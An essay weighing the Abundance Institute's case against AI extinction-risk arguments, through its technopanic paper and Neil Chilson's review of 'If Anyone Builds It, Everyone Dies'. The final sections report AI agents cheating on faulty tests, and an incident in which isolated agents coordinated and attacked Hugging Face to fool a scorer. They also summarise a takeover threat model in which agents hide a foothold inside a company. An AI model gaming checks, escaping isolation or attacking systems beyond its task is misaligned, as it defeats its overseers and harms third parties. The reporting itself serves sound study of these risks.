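# The Abundance Institute's case against AI existential-risk arguments and the AI safety lobby

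## The institute and the debate it entered

The Abundance Institute is a non-profit policy group in Utah that campaigns for light regulation of new technologies, mainly artificial intelligence (AI) and energy. Chris Koopman, a lawyer and technology-policy researcher, founded it in 2024 and is its chief executive. Its staff regularly criticize the claim that advanced AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which humanity could not recover. They argue that the evidence for the claim is weak, that donors close to the effective altruism philanthropic movement have amplified it, and that laws based on it would do more harm than good. Their opponents include prominent AI researchers, the heads of some companies building the technology, and advocacy groups that critics collectively call the AI safety lobby.

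### People and money

Koopman and his head of AI policy, Neil Chilson, both came from the Center for Growth and Opportunity (CGO), which Utah State University set up inside its business school in 2017. Koopman was CGO's executive director and, according to its staff profile *Christopher Koopman*, had previously directed technology policy at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University in Virginia. In the University of Utah's *Abundance Institute brings optimistic view to U partnership*, he says he started the institute to fix the obstacles he had spent years studying. His model is the World Wide Web of the early 1990s, which grew quickly while governments mostly left it alone.

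The Abundance Institute works as much on public attitudes toward technology as on law. In late 2024 its home page opened with the line "Fear is costing us our future". Its listed aims included shifting the popular story about technology "from pessimism to optimism" and shaping policy before a technology reaches the mainstream. Koopman and his colleagues think they came to AI about ten years late, which is why a think tank with a dozen staff spends so much effort on how people talk about AI as well as on bills.

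Civic Intelligence's *Utah Nonprofit Organizations*, a directory built from tax filings, shows that the institute had revenue of $7,096,663 for 2024 and assets of $1,532,853. The directory doesn't list donors, whose names American charities of this kind need not publish. Google's *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations*, the company's disclosure for 2025, lists the institute among the groups that receive the largest contributions from its American policy team, but gives no amounts. The American Civil Liberties Union and the left-leaning Center for American Progress are on the same list, so being included is poor evidence of shared views, though Google has an obvious interest in light rules for AI.

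*Neil Chilson*, a page on the watchdog database LittleSis, labels the institute "Koch-backed", after the industrialist Charles Koch, whose foundations finance free-market causes, but shows no grant. The Koch links on record are indirect. *Koch and Utah State University*, on the watchdog site SourceWatch, lists a $25 million pledge to the university in 2017, the year CGO opened. The Charles Koch Foundation's *The Center for Growth and Opportunity* (2021) is a friendly profile of the centre. Chilson once worked at the Charles Koch Institute, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *Neil Chilson*. Who funds an argument has no bearing on whether it is sound, but the institute's funding is fair to examine here because its staff later made their opponents' funding part of their case.

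Chilson wrote most of the arguments in dispute, and his career helps to explain them. He is a lawyer with a master's degree in computer science. According to *About Neil* (2025), the biography he supplied to a congressional committee, he joined the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection and competition agency, in 2014 and later became its chief technologist. The FTC mostly acts after the fact, bringing cases against companies that have deceived or injured their customers. Chilson convened a workshop there on "informational injury", the problem of what counts as harm when a company mishandles personal data. That work leads easily to asking what injury AI has caused so far, and to distrusting rules that nobody can tie to an injury.

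In 2024 Taylor Barkley, the institute's director of public policy, wrote a paper with Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, another think tank that favours light regulation. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) treated the alarm about AI as a panic that drives bad policy.

### The argument they oppose

The case for taking extinction seriously begins with capability and does not require the machine to be malicious or conscious. AI may eventually far surpass people at nearly every mental task, a level researchers call superintelligence. Several companies are openly trying to reach it, and progress has been fast. Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI company, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models could hardly produce one sensible line of code four years earlier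 and now do most of the programming at the major AI firms.

Engineers train a modern AI system on vast amounts of data and reward the outputs they like, rather than writing its goals into it line by line. Nobody can yet confidently predict how such a system will behave in a situation that its training never covered. Alignment is the effort to make a system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. If that effort falls a little short in a very capable system, the system could come into conflict with people over resources or over being switched off, whatever its goal. This is because most goals are easier to reach with more money, energy and computing power, and almost none are easier to reach after being switched off. Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, summarised the argument in 2023 in a passage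 that Weiss-Blatt and colleagues reproduce. If superintelligence drives humanity extinct, he wrote, it will probably be "because it turned competent, with goals misaligned with ours".

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, reaches the same conclusion through an argument about competition. He argues that rivalry among AI systems may favour the selfish ones, and that people have reason to hand over more and more power to systems they cannot reliably control, so the systems would not need to seize it.

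The claim that the result could be irreversible turns this engineering worry into a political demand. Societies have usually learned to manage machines through accidents. After boilers burst and aircraft crashed, engineers and legislators wrote better rules. Extinction would leave no one to learn from it, so if it is a real possibility, the argument goes, governments should act before harm appears.

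A reader can accept any one of these claims and still reject the next, so people who agree about the technology can differ enormously about the danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the best-known pessimist, has put the chance of human survival at roughly zero. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, estimated the danger at more than 10 percent. He was backing a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned with a warning that the people building advanced AI sincerely believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposes slowing AI down, includes both statements in *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (2026). Such numbers are informed judgments, because there are no past cases from which to calculate them.

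### Two letters in the spring of 2023

Specialists had argued about existential risk from AI for two decades before OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, released in November 2022, brought the debate to a mass audience. Two open letters then made it an issue for governments.

The Future of Life Institute published the first letter on 22 March 2023. Its signatories called on every AI laboratory to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight days earlier. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree to one quickly. During the pause, developers and outside experts were to write shared safety rules for advanced AI. The signatories worried about propaganda and the automation of jobs as well as extinction, and they said they opposed only the race to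 build ever larger models, not AI research in general. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, signed the letter, as did Elon Musk and thousands of others. Yudkowsky declined to sign because he thought it asked for too little. No leading laboratory announced a pause.

Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety published the second on 30 May, a single sentence stating that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed again, as did Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of the field, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It proposed no policy, which made it easy to sign. It showed that people who knew the technology well were worried, but it did not give their reasons.

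By the middle of that year, the Center for Growth and Opportunity, which Chilson had recently joined, had responded in an article headlined "Pausing AI development would be a mistake". The headline also included advice to Congress not to meddle, "for now". Weiss-Blatt and her co-authors later described the two letters as the point when the idea that AI could kill everyone moved from the tabloids into respectable newspapers.

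### Effective altruism

Some of the people and much of the money behind organised work on AI risk come from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar. It took shape around 2010 among Oxford philosophers and American charity analysts, who compared charities by measurable results and tended to recommend things like malaria nets. The same kind of comparison led some of them to AI. With eight billion people alive, a project that lowered the chance of human extinction by one in ten thousand would save 800,000 lives on average, not counting future generations. Few charities can match that. But the estimate depends on the one-in-ten-thousand figure, which nobody can measure the way a field trial measures malaria deaths, and much of the criticism of EA focuses on this weakness.

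The largest funder in this area is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and is backed by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. EA and concern about AI are quite different things, though, since many effective altruists work on global health or farm animals, and Hinton and Bengio came to their fears about AI through their own research.

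Koopman told the Deseret News (*University of Utah partners with Abundance Institute*, 2025) that he works for the "businesses, industries and innovators that don't exist yet". Effective altruists who worry about extinction also claim to speak for people who do not exist yet, but the two camps disagree about what threatens those they speak for.

### Rules before harm or penalties after it

The quarrel over AI involves an older choice between two ways of governing risk. Precautionary regulation restricts a technology before anyone has shown harm, often by requiring prior approval or proof of safety. In the United States, for example, a company may not sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration has approved it. After-the-fact enforcement leaves people free to build and sell, and relies on lawsuits and penalties when something goes wrong. Most software has developed under this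 second system.

When precautionary regulation goes wrong, the harm is hard to see because it consists of useful things that nobody builds. The failures of after-the-fact enforcement are public, because it begins only once somebody has been hurt. In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell analyzed when each approach works better. He found that liability works better when companies understand the risks of their products better than regulators do. Regulation works better when the damage could exceed what the company can pay, since the threat of a lawsuit is then too weak a deterrent. Frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time, meet both conditions, because their developers know far more about them than any official does and no developer could pay for a catastrophe.

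Precautionary proposals also vary widely in strictness. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went to the strict end in September 2026 with a bill to ban superintelligence. Thierer and a colleague attacked it within days in the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026). Most safety advocates have asked for much less. Amodei describes their main requests so far as transparency laws, export controls on chips and the collection of data on jobs, and adds that these are no longer enough.

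The Abundance Institute's staff stand close to the other end of the debate. When the White House was collecting advice for a national AI plan in March 2025, Chilson and Smith (2025), in *Comment on Request for Information*, urged it to declare that American AI rules would be "light touch, permissionless, and innovator-led". "Permissionless" means that nobody needs approval before building something. Josh Smith leads the institute's energy work, and the two men note that the views are their own. They argue that rules should cover particular uses of AI, because a general-purpose model poses no inherent risk to consumers until somebody puts it to a particular use. They also want officials to ask, among other things, whether each proposed federal AI rule significantly reduces "empirical and significant risks".

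A rule is usually considered worth having if *p* × *r* × *L* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance of the disaster, *r* is the share of that chance the rule removes, *L* is the loss if the disaster happens and *C* is the cost of the rule. People who fear extinction point to the size of *L*, while Chilson and Smith ask for evidence about *p* and *r*. It is hard for a danger that has never occurred to pass a test that admits only empirical risks, however large the loss would be.

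The preference rests on the theory of emergent order, which is reflected in the title of Chilson's book, *Getting Out of Control: Emergent Leadership in a Complex World*. The theory holds that useful patterns, such as languages and market prices, can arise from many people acting on what they each know, without anyone designing the whole. Friedrich Hayek, the economist most closely associated with the idea, argued in 1945 that no central planner can gather the facts needed for the job, because they are scattered among millions of people. A regulator who writes rules for AI in advance faces the same difficulty, because the technology's uses and the remedies for its faults have yet to be discovered. Chilson and Smith apply this reasoning to liability when they write that the makers of a model "cannot predict every possible use by third parties".

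Amodei concedes much of this. He writes that while AI's radical effects were still absent, it was hard even for people who wanted policies to design the right ones. But he draws the opposite lesson, because Congress can take several years to act and AI may be transformed in the meantime. Hayek's planner could at least wait for prices to change and try again. The two sides disagree about whether governments would get a second try with a misaligned superintelligence.

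The institute's staff would also reduce the penalties for harm after it occurs. Chilson and Smith want liability to fall mainly on businesses that deploy AI in products, and they suggest a law limiting what a developer owes when third parties do damage with its model. This position is coherent for fraud or deepfakes, where there is a wrongdoer to pursue. But their proposal doesn't address the extinction argument's central case, in which a model causes harm by pursuing its own goals, possibly while still inside the laboratory that trained it.

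## 2024: the paper on AI technopanic

*The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* came out in May 2024, a year after the two open letters. Barkley was the only one of its three authors who worked for the institute. Much of the argument therefore came from Thierer and from Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter called AI Panic.

Thierer defined the paper's key term, "technopanic", in a 2013 law-review article as an intense public, political and academic response to a new medium or technology. This definition leaves open whether the response is justified. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues admit this at the start, writing that algorithmic systems "can pose real threats" and that many critics of AI have argued calmly. They object to people who use fear to push officials into extreme measures. A reader could therefore accept everything they say about panic and still think that extinction is a serious possibility.

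### Signs and motives

The paper lists four signs that panic has shaped a piece of writing. The writer may use religious language about godlike machines or the end times, or keep alluding to films such as *The Terminator* and then show sympathy for violence or sabotage. The other two signs are that writers call for sweeping state control and that they ignore the downsides of their remedies.

The paper lists many examples of technopanic. In *Time* in March 2023, Yudkowsky wanted governments to be willing to bomb a data centre that broke an international ban, even at some risk of nuclear war. Michael Cuenco, an editor at *American Affairs*, called for an indefinite ban on AI, borrowing the phrase "Butlerian Jihad" from the *Dune* novels, where it means a war against thinking machines. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel suggested that activists vandalize the headquarters of Microsoft and OpenAI. But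 the list also includes Tegmark's argument about misaligned goals and Hendrycks's about competition between AI systems, which are claims about cause and effect that a critic can try to rebut. Calling for sweeping controls is also a poor sign of panic, because such controls would be sensible if the danger were as great as the writer believes.

Weiss-Blatt sorts the people who spread the alarm by motive. She uses "Panic-as-a-Business" to describe the attitude of non-profits and researchers, many of them linked to effective altruism, who believe that a superintelligence will wipe out humanity and want all resources devoted to preventing it. "AI Panic Marketing" describes the attitude of companies that present their own product as frighteningly powerful and then advertise how much they spend on controlling it. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, explained that making people fear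 your work helps convince them it is powerful.

Some of the evidence for the marketing motive is good. In July 2023, the *New York Times* ran a profile of Anthropic, full of its employees' worries about doom, on the day the company launched a new chatbot. That same month OpenAI warned that superintelligence could lead to human extinction and promised 20 percent of its computing power to a new "Superalignment" team. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, the month the paper came out, and Jan Leike, who had helped to lead it, complained as he left that it had struggled to get computing power. The promise now looks more like advertising than it did when the paper was written. But a marketing motive doesn't explain why Leike resigned over what he saw as OpenAI's neglect of safety, or why Hinton had left Google a year earlier to speak freely about the danger.

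"Panic-as-a-Business" is an odd label for a motive, since Weiss-Blatt's own paraphrase of the attitude begins "We believe", which describes people who are sincere as well as funded. Their funding may well explain why so many of them work on the problem and why the public hears from them so often, but it doesn't show whether they are right.

A roofer who tells you that your roof leaks will profit from the repair, so it makes sense to discount his word and look in the attic, but not to conclude that the roof is sound. A warning is evidence of danger only to the extent that the speaker is more likely to give it when the danger is real than when it isn't. If the speaker is equally likely to give it either way, the listener's estimate of the danger shouldn't change. A motive can therefore make a warning worthless as evidence, but it can't turn the warning into evidence of safety. It also has no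 bearing on an argument whose steps the listener can check. The same reasoning applies to the institute, whose supporters include Google.

### What the signers of the pause letter believed

One way to avoid the problem of motive is to ask people who have little to gain financially. In the spring of 2023, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tried this with early signatories of the pause letter, many of them academics. For *Why They're Worried*, a paper for a university course, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signatories.

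Weiss-Blatt and colleagues cite these interviews as proof that the signatories' concerns did not centre on extinction "at all". The interviews mostly support this. A large majority did not expect an apocalypse, and almost nobody expected the pause to happen. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, disagreed with nearly every line of the letter he had signed. But "at all" is an overstatement, because a few signatories did fear extinction. One of them, James Koppel, argued that even a 1 percent chance of wiping out humanity was reason enough not to build powerful AI.

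The technopanic paper also omits what the signatories agreed on. According to Struckman and Kupiec, all of them thought AI companies were moving too fast, and none thought society could leave AI entirely to the free market. Vardi valued the letter because it was the first public statement by many technology leaders to say so. He was also one of three respondents who raised the idea of controlling advanced AI as tightly as nuclear and biological weapons. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said regulation had made aviation both innovative and safe. The signatories' worries included disinformation, fraud, unemployment and the power of a few large companies.

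The interviews are decent evidence that the first letter made belief in extinction look more common than it was, though the sample is small, only about a quarter of the emails got a response, and the students warn of bias in whom they reached. The interviews are not evidence for the light regulation that the institute favours. They also provide no information about the second letter, which was a single sentence about extinction, so its signatories can hardly have been thinking mainly of job losses.

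### Headlines and polls

The paper gives a familiar explanation for the press coverage. Newspapers with shrinking staffs and falling advertising revenue need readers, and catastrophe attracts them. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, reported that his column on "God-like AI" was the most-read story in the *Financial Times* on the day it appeared. An editor at the *Guardian* found that a piece on worst-case scenarios drew five times as many readers as one on best-case scenarios. Outlets then competed to be more alarming, until *Time* put "The End of Humanity" on its cover in June 2023. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on anecdotes. The paper doesn't count how many articles dealt with extinction and how many with jobs, copyright or bias, so it doesn't establish its claim that extinction got the most attention.

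Weiss-Blatt and colleagues cite opinion polls to show that the alarm changed people's minds. Their most telling figures come from Monmouth University, which asked Americans in 2015 and 2023 whether they worried that AI could threaten the existence of the human race. The paper puts the share who were very or somewhat worried at 44 percent in 2015 and 56 percent in 2023. Monmouth's own report, *Artificial Intelligence Use Prompts Concerns* (2023), gives 55 percent for the later year, a trivial difference. The rise is probably real. The 2023 poll had a margin of error of 5.7 points, and even if the 2015 poll was just as imprecise, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about eight points.

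But neither the letters nor the wave of headlines that followed them can have caused this rise, because the poll came first. Monmouth's interviewers made their calls between 26 and 30 January 2023, and the university released the results on 15 February, five weeks before the pause letter. The *New York Times* article that the paper treats as the turning point in the coverage, about a disturbing conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, came out on 16 February. Earlier events might have caused the rise, such as the release of ChatGPT two months before the poll. Sixty percent of the respondents had heard of products like it.

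Other answers in the same poll are mixed evidence for the paper's argument. Opinions about AI's effect on jobs and quality of life had barely moved since 2015, so something specific to the fear of extinction had changed, which fits that argument. But people who had heard a lot about recent AI developments were about as worried as people who had heard little or nothing. If frightening coverage caused the fear, those who saw the most of it should have been more afraid, unless some other difference between the groups hid the effect.

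The Monmouth University Poll also asked about regulation, and the answers fit poorly with the idea that fear of extinction drives demand for it. A 55 percent majority already favoured a federal agency for AI modelled on the one that approves medicines. Support was highest, at 76 percent, among adults under 35, the age group least worried about human survival. It was just under half among older people, who worried more.

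The paper's other main piece of evidence fits the timing of the letters better. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* shows that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in August 2023. Both letters came out between those dates, but millions of people also first tried a chatbot in that period. Pew asked about the growing use of AI in daily life, which people can dislike because they worry about their privacy or jobs, without thinking about extinction. Concern rose by 16 points among people who had heard a lot about AI and by 19 points among those who had heard a little. The letters may have contributed to the rise, but these figures cannot show by how much.

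### From public fear to law

Politicians come last in the chain. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues report that American legislators had introduced more than 90 AI bills by the middle of 2023, and that by April 2024 there were nearly 600 in the states and almost 100 in Congress. These totals cover AI bills of every kind, so they are weak evidence of the influence of extinction fears. Some of the paper's other examples are weak for the same reason. Italy banned ChatGPT for a month over privacy, and Senator Josh Hawley's plan for licences and lawsuits was largely about privacy and children. The State Department paid $250,000 for a report that compared advanced AI to weapons of mass destruction, but it commissioned that report in November 2022, before either letter. A better example is Hogarth, whom Britain put in charge of its new AI taskforce two months after his column called for governments to confine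 the most advanced research to a secure "island".

The paper cites two examples of where fear can lead: the internment of Japanese Americans in the Second World War, and the Patriot Act, the surveillance law that Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Both are fair warnings, but we can't judge from a list of bad laws how often frightened legislators get it wrong. Fear has also produced good law. After the sedative thalidomide caused thousands of birth defects, mostly in Europe, Congress in 1962 required drug companies to prove that their products worked.

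### Nuclear weapons and electricity

The paper's case is stronger on the dangers of some of the proposed remedies. In 2019 Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, suggested that mass surveillance under some form of global government might be needed to stop people from using a future technology to destroy civilization. He imagined a "freedom tag", a necklace with cameras that would let the authorities watch for dangerous activity. Bostrom admitted that the idea carried huge risks. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues reply that nations would fight for control of such an authority and that global totalitarianism would itself be a catastrophe. They are right. Anyone who multiplies a small chance of extinction by an immense loss should do the same calculation for a tyranny with no rivals left to overthrow it. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues accept, though, that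 most people who worry about existential risk do not go as far as Bostrom.

They compare him to the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who argued in 1951 that humanity might not survive the century unless a single government controlled all the major weapons, though he also allowed for a third outcome, a collapse into barbarism. The world did not follow his advice, and humanity survived. The authors conclude that nuclear risk has been managed in a "multistakeholder, voluntary, and (mostly) peaceful manner", and that a technology that is not a weapon should be easier to handle.

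Nuclear treaties are "voluntary" in the sense that states choose which to sign, and North Korea left the main one in 2003, but they bind the countries that stay in. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons must let international inspectors check that nobody is diverting uranium or plutonium to make bombs. From 1988, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites. Exporting countries restrict the sale of enrichment equipment, and an American company needs a federal licence to enrich uranium or run a reactor. The world did without Russell's government, but it relied on many compulsory rules. It was also lucky, most famously in 1983, when a Soviet officer correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false.

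The AI proposals that the authors treat as sweeping include tracking advanced chips and licensing the most powerful systems. Both look much like the controls on uranium. The authors also call comparing the risks of AI with those of nuclear weapons "inaccurate and unhelpful", which is hard to reconcile with their inference that success with one makes success with the other more likely. AI may be harder to control than nuclear weapons in one respect, because anyone who steals a model can copy it at almost no cost.

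Nuclear power is a better example for their argument, because precaution did cause harm there and few people noticed. They argue that fear of the bomb spread to reactors and held back a cheap source of energy for decades. High construction costs also held it back. But coal smoke kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear plants do, even counting accidents, so closing reactors and burning coal instead leads to more deaths.

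The paper's comparison with electricity works against its argument. It describes the early panic over electric power and says that society would have suffered if policymakers had acted on it. Policymakers did act. An 1884 New York law required wires in the largest cities to go underground, and after a lineman died in front of a Manhattan crowd in 1889, city crews cut down many of the overhead lines. A national wiring code followed in 1897. Electricity still spread, and safer wiring may have helped.

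Many of these rules followed deaths, so the history of electricity fits the paper's main advice to policymakers, which is to act on "actual harms, not hypothetical ones". The history of nuclear arms control doesn't fit it, because no two countries have ever used nuclear weapons on each other, and a government that followed the advice strictly would have had no reason to sign treaties to prevent such an exchange. The advice also doesn't cover cases between a harm that has occurred and one that somebody has imagined, such as a dangerous fault that engineers find in testing.

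### The forecast that fear would fade

The paper makes one prediction that later evidence can test. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues expected doomsaying to lose its dominance because panics run in cycles. They reproduce a chart from the Center for Data Innovation in which fear of a new technology rises, peaks and then declines as people get used to it and see its benefits. They gave no date, and polls test the forecast only indirectly because it was more about public debate than private opinion. But if familiarity calms people, the effect should have begun to show by now.

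Pew Research Center has asked its question about daily life every year since 2021. The percentages below come from its *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*.

| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
| 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
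| 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

Concern about AI jumped once and then held steady while Americans became much more familiar with the technology. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) reported that chatbot use had grown substantially since the summer of 2024 and that roughly one in four adults used chatbots every day. Even so, more people expected AI to affect them negatively than positively.

Fear of extinction has also persisted. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues cite a Reuters poll from May 2023 in which 61 percent of Americans saw AI as a threat to humanity's future, and Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reports almost the same figure more than three years later. In September 2026, after a series of warnings about rogue AI agents, 73 percent of respondents in the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) were very or somewhat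 concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Quinnipiac's 2023 question, which the technopanic paper also cites, was worded differently, so the two results do not establish a trend.

Political loyalty now seems to matter more than it did. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were worried about this in 2023. By 2026, 61 percent of liberals were worried, while the figure for conservatives was almost unchanged at 44 percent. A cycle driven by familiarity would not obviously split people this way, since both groups have been exposed to the same chatbots.

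The public may still be wrong about the danger, and it doesn't simply share Yudkowsky's view. Asked to choose, 52 percent of Quinnipiac University Poll respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about autonomous AI agents doing so. That is fairly close to the technopanic paper's advice to "see humans at the helm, not machines". But 86 percent of respondents also wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed the technology down.

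## 2025: Chilson's reply to "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for a general audience that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction. The technopanic paper had dealt mostly with motives and headlines. Neil Chilson's review of the book for the libertarian magazine Reason, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, attacked its chain of reasoning.

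In "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies", Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill every human being. They define intelligence as "the work of predicting the world, and the work of steering the world", and they expect computers to surpass people at both because computers are faster, have perfect memory, and can copy and redesign themselves. They argue that because engineers grow such systems through training, the systems' goals will be at least slightly misaligned, and a superintelligence would eliminate anyone who interfered with those goals.

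Because they consider this outcome close to certain, they want governments to stop all AI research and make it a crime. Under their plan, nobody could own more than eight of the most advanced AI chips without oversight. An international coalition would destroy rogue data centres by "cyberattacks or sabotage or conventional airstrikes", even at the risk of nuclear war.

### Predicting and steering

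Chilson thinks the book's problems start with its definition of intelligence, which covers both understanding the world and steering it. He argues that these are separate abilities. If intelligence includes steering, then any sufficiently intelligent machine shapes the world by definition, and the danger follows from the choice of words. His counterexample is Google Maps, which predicts how long a commute will take but can't drive the car or clear the traffic. He writes that steering also requires feedback, memory, persistent goals and some means of acting.

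Chilson is right that expecting machines to get better at answering questions doesn't commit a reader to expecting machines with goals. But Yudkowsky and Soares could make their argument without the word "intelligence". They could say that companies are trying to build machines that both predict and steer better than people, that nobody knows how to choose those machines' goals, and that people would lose a conflict with them. None of these claims is true by definition, because each could be false.

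The authors also distinguish prediction from steering more sharply than Chilson suggests. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the book's online supplement, explains that developers can score predictions objectively, using the logarithm of the probability that a system gave to what actually happened. If an event has probability *p* and the system reports *q*, its average score is *p* log *q* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*), which is highest when *q* equals *p*. Good predictors therefore converge on the same answers. Skill at steering doesn't lead to the same goals, since two equally skilled generals can fight for opposite sides. More training tends to correct a system's mistaken predictions, but it won't automatically correct a goal that people dislike. Even *IABIED Paradigm Confusion and Overconfidence*, a forum post critical of the book, praises this distinction.

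Yudkowsky and Soares answer the suggestion that a machine could safely predict without steering by arguing that good prediction can require action. A physicist who wants to predict how matter behaves may have to design an experiment, discover halfway through that it needs stronger magnets, and change the plan. Deciding what to think about next is also a small act of steering. Chilson replies that this shows only that a system will miss some predictions if it can't act. A weather model that can run experiments will be more accurate than one that can't, but it won't control the weather.

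His answer is logically sound. A machine that only makes predictions is possible, and it would probably be safer. But the weather model that runs experiments does steer something, even if only the balloons and aircraft that collect its data. Google Maps isn't a pure predictor either, because it recommends routes, and the drivers who follow them change the traffic. Whether developers will stop at prediction depends on commercial incentives, and they were already selling systems that act by the time Chilson wrote.

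### Where an agent's goals come from

Chilson knew about these systems, called agents, which carry out tasks by running programs, searching the web and using other tools. He argues that the language model inside an agent still only predicts the next element in a sequence. He says the parts that set goals, plan and execute "rely on traditional, interpretable techniques", so engineers have crafted them and can understand them. If this were true, it would remove much of the worry raised in the book, because an engineer could find the code that sets a bad goal and rewrite it.

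His description fits some of the agents that hobbyists built in 2023 by wrapping a language model in hand-written instructions. By 2025 it was a poor description of the leading systems, because developers had begun to train the models themselves to act. In this training, called reinforcement learning, a model that has already learned to predict text attempts a task such as repairing a program, taking many steps and using tools, and an automatic check scores the result. The training process then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make successful sequences of actions more likely. Nobody writes the plans that this training produces. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposal from MIRI's policy staff, write that no one can adjust the weights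 by hand to give a model a particular goal. The hand-built part of an agent can be little more than a program that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results.

Seventeen experiments test Chilson's claim fairly directly. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. The agents had the same five simple tools, for reading and writing files, running the tests and submitting work.

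In one comparison, agents could see that the automatic check had accepted one cheat by a teammate. Among agents running one OpenAI model, 96 percent then cheated, as did 58 percent of those running another. Agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The tools and the rule were the same, so the difference almost certainly came from the models, the part that developers grow.

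Vaid also found that agents' behaviour depended heavily on what their teammates did. Only 7 percent of agents cheated when working alone in the first experiment. In teams, 94 percent of those who saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. After an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat still cheated.

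Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. One of Vaid's explanations for the results is that the cheat showed agents a working method, which language models readily copy. This explanation is close to Chilson's picture of a sophisticated pattern-matcher.

Copying is a less convincing explanation for what happened at OpenAI in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an incident that began during a test of hacking skills. Two of the investigators work for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The cheating usually started with agents whose tasks were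 impossible because of a flaw in the test. The agents that joined the attack seem to have done so mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

The agents divided up the work. One sent out hundreds of assignments, and others risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Some projects outlasted the agents that worked on them. The campaign had the four things Chilson says steering requires: feedback, memory, persistent goals and a means of acting. No engineer had designed it. The investigators covered only about a week of activity and relied heavily on AI tools to read the records, tools they say are often unreliable. Those limits cast more doubt on the details than on the basic finding that trained models can pursue a forbidden goal together over several days.

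None of this shows that such systems would try to kill anyone. The agents cheated to get a passing score, and Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary under the same title that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". Vaid's agents didn't carry a lasting goal from job to job either. In one continuous conversation, 70 percent of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the gap shrank to 39 percent against 32. An AI that plotted against humanity would need a much longer-lasting goal, as well as the ability to win.

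In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, gives her personal view that, compared with the cheats known six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She argues that another jump of the same size in scale, cooperation and deceptiveness could motivate agents to keep a hidden foothold inside an AI company and then bring newer models into the scheme. She adds that the July agents weren't trying very hard to be sneaky. Her percentage is an impression, because nobody can measure the distance to a takeover. The later steps in her account, in which the agents gain control of a company and then of hard power, remain untested.

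Chilson wants governance to address "real risks", among which he lists cybersecurity and misuse, but in this incident one of those risks overlapped with the kind of behaviour the book warns about. The attack on Hugging Face was a cybersecurity failure that happened because AI agents were pursuing an aim their operators hadn't given them.

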